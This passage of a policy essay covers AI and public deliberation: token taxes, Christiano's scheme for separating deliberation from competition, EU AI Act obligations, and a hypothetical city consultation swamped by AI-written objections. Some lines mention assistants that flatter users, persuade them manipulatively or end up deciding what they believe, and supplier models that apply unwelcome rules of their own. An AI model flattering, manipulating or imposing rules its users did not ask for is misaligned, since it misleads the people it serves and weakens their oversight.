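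Tokens are hard to count because the same sentence produces different numbers in different models and languages, and some models generate reasoning that outsiders can't see. Under the proposal, cloud companies would first try to verify a provider's count from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard charge for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Only auditor access is workable at present. But a tax set as a percentage of the bill may not need a token count, because a tax office could check invoices, as it does for value added tax.

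A tax on computation would be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that a developer who halved the computation behind an answer would halve its tax, whereas the number of tokens would stay the same. This is a good argument for a fixed charge per token, but revenue from a percentage surcharge would also fall if the developer passed the savings on to customers.

### Time to think without losing

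A citizens' panel gives a few dozen people time to think without having to compete, and Christiano has proposed something similar for everyone. Competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread fastest and to rely on whichever AI is available first, even if they would rather wait. Pausing all competition would mean stopping economic growth as well as wars, so he suggests decoupling deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money and provide security on people's behalf, while people took as long as they needed to work out what they wanted. People would then decide how to use what the systems had gained for them, and instruct the systems accordingly.

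Suppose a small country wants ten years to decide whether AI tutors should teach its children. If its neighbours adopt the tutors at once and grow richer, the country may have to do the same or become dependent on those neighbours. Under Christiano's proposal, the country's AI systems would keep its economy and defences level with its neighbours', so it would lose little by taking ten years to decide.

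Christiano admits that persuasion is hard to fit into this scheme. People deliberate by talking to each other, which also gives them a chance to manipulate each other. An assistant that blocked every manipulative argument would have to judge which arguments were manipulative, and might end up deciding what its user believed.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the deeper objection that competition may be what keeps people's reasoning sound. On this view, the habits of argument that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or poverty. Without such pressure, people might drift into worse habits and never recover. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check but saw little evidence that the decline would be permanent. Dai guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value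 by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed about a fifth, and thought competition might prevent a quarter of that loss. Nobody has data that could settle the question, but even the lower guess is a large loss.

Slow deliberation also makes bargaining harder. Two countries may readily agree to respect each other while neither knows which will become stronger. If their AI systems compete faster than their citizens deliberate, one country may be far ahead before they agree on anything.

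Decoupling would require everyone to have reliable AI of similar quality, because people with weaker systems would fall behind while they were thinking. It would also require enforceable agreements against manipulation, and property rights that held even when a government could seize a data centre. It would probably preserve much of the inequality that existed when it began. The technology isn't ready either, since separate agents coordinated badly in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues.

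Smaller versions are possible now, such as a city refusing any developer's offer that expires before a consultation ends. Christiano also favours restricting some binding commitments that AI might make easier. For example, a rule could bar people from instructing an assistant to protect their present beliefs for ever.

### Safeguards inside institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend testing institutions in simulation before they come under pressure. An agency could have models play thousands of commenters, then find the volume at which its staff stop noticing useful submissions. Simulated commenters inherit the models' biases, so the agency should first check that the simulation can reproduce a past consultation. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which five English planning authorities ran a summary tool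 on past consultations and had planning officers review the results.

Safeguards can also become stricter as AI takes on more important work. Under the draft's proposal for "Institutional Safety Levels", a court could let AI draft internal research memos with few formalities. If the AI began recommending bail or sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, have a person approve each decision, offer an appeal, and keep full records, including the model's instructions, sources and uncertainty. These safeguards would not help if the person approving the decisions had only four minutes for each.

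An office that uses several suppliers can compare their answers and leave a supplier whose model starts applying unwelcome rules. This costs more and works only if the office can switch without rebuilding its systems, so the draft would make compatibility a condition of purchase.

People dealing with a ministry or company that has powerful AI may need AI of their own. An agent that worked only for its user could filter out manipulative content, find benefits the user was owed, or help answer a baseless lawsuit meant to exhaust them. Community groups could use agents to follow official plans that they lack the staff to read. But these agents would also add to the number of requests that institutions receive, and they can't do everything a citizen does. Someone who sits on a panel may change their mind after listening to a neighbour, but an agent sent in their place might only repeat their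 original view.

### What the law requires now

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age, disability or poverty. The ban applies only if the distortion is substantial and reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate is therefore generally legal, and an assistant that flatters its users probably is too.

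The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that took effect that month postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits, helps judges apply the law or is meant to influence how people vote.

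Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Since October 2025, paid political adverts have had to carry a label, and advertisers have needed people's explicit consent to target them online using their personal data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that AI regulation still focuses mostly on individual harms and specific uses, so it does little to address problems such as a million lawful submissions to the same office.

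### A housing plan from start to finish

A hypothetical city of 200,000 people in an EU country is consulting on sites for 4,000 homes. Its last plan drew 600 submissions. Three weeks in, this one has drawn 6,000, many of them apparently automated objections. The planning office has bought an AI tool to summarise them. Opponents are sending residents personalised messages, and residents are asking AI assistants to write their responses.

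Much of this has already happened in England. The MJ reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who sent more than 500 emails, all seemingly written by AI, about another application. It also mentions an objector who accidentally submitted a whole conversation with ChatGPT. The objector had asked whether there was anything to add, and ChatGPT had suggested objections about flood risk and heritage.

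#### Identifying and ranking the points

The city has four pressure points to record: the automated objections, residents' assistants, opponents' messages and the office's summary tool. If it blocked the automated objections, residents would still use their assistants, opponents would still send messages, and the office would probably keep the summary tool because it saves time.

A British minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Planning* (2025), said that public submissions on major infrastructure projects help examiners identify and understand the relevant matters. If the city takes the same view, the worst outcome is to miss a fact that should change the plan. Its planners make these estimates:

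| Pressure point | What could go wrong | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' assistants | Nobody mentions a fact that rules out a site, such as a drain that floods every winter | 20% | €6 million | €1.2 million |
| AI summaries | Someone mentions such a fact, but the summary omits it | 15% | €6 million | €0.9 million |
| Targeted messages | A false claim turns the council against the plan, and work starts again | 10% | €5 million | €0.5 million |
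| Automated objections | Staff need overtime and the plan is late | 90% | €0.4 million | €0.36 million |

The most visible problem ranks last because overtime costs far less than building on the wrong site. The numbers are invented, and a real office should have several people make their estimates separately. The ranking depends heavily on the estimated chance that the targeted messages change the result of the vote. If that chance were 30 per cent, their expected cost would be €1.5 million and they would rank first. Before it commits its budget, the city should therefore ask residents to forward the messages they receive.

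#### Choosing the responses

The planners start by adding a short box at the top of the form with the question "What do you know about this site that the plan has missed?" They also take answers by telephone and visit each site. These changes cost €50,000. If they halve the risk that nobody mentions the drain, they save an expected €600,000.

Officers then read every answer in that box themselves. At one minute each, 6,000 answers take 100 hours. Reading the full submissions at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about seven weeks for four officers, so the AI tool summarises the rest of each submission. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes an English pilot in which such a tool cut one analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But preparing the data and correcting the output took some authorities two to three weeks, and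 in Greenwich the tool matched some comments to the wrong policies. Respondents in Greater Cambridge could opt out of AI summaries, and about 5 per cent did.

Before relying on the tool, the planners add 40 invented letters, each containing one important local fact, to the file of an old consultation. If the summary includes fewer than 36 of these facts, officers will also read the full submissions about any disputed site. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly include this kind of tool, so the city writes its own requirements for records and testing into the contract.

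The city responds to the targeted messages by publishing the claims that residents forward and answering them within two days. A citizens' panel would cost €250,000. If it halved the expected cost of the messages, it would only break even, so the planners keep it in reserve. They also check whether the senders paid for online targeting, which could bring the messages under the rules on political advertising.

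To handle the automated objections, the city uses software to group near-identical texts and announces that the number of objections won't affect its decision. It doesn't charge a fee to object, because a fee might deter the one person who knows about the drain. Schmitz and colleagues found that officials in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches. Doing that here would save time too, but officers could dismiss the objection about the drain along with the rest.

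#### What would prove the planners wrong

Before the council votes, the city interviews 200 randomly chosen people who live near the sites. If 2 per cent of the neighbours know about the drain, the sample has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The planners agree in advance that they chose badly if the interviews reveal even one fact that officers had missed and that rules out a site. If that fact was in the submissions, the problem lay in the reading and summaries. Otherwise the new question failed to bring it out, and the city should send people to knock on doors next time.

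The interviewers also ask what people believe about the plan. If the officers missed no important fact but a third of the neighbours believe the same false claim, the planners ranked the targeted messages too low. The council should then postpone the vote and convene the panel.
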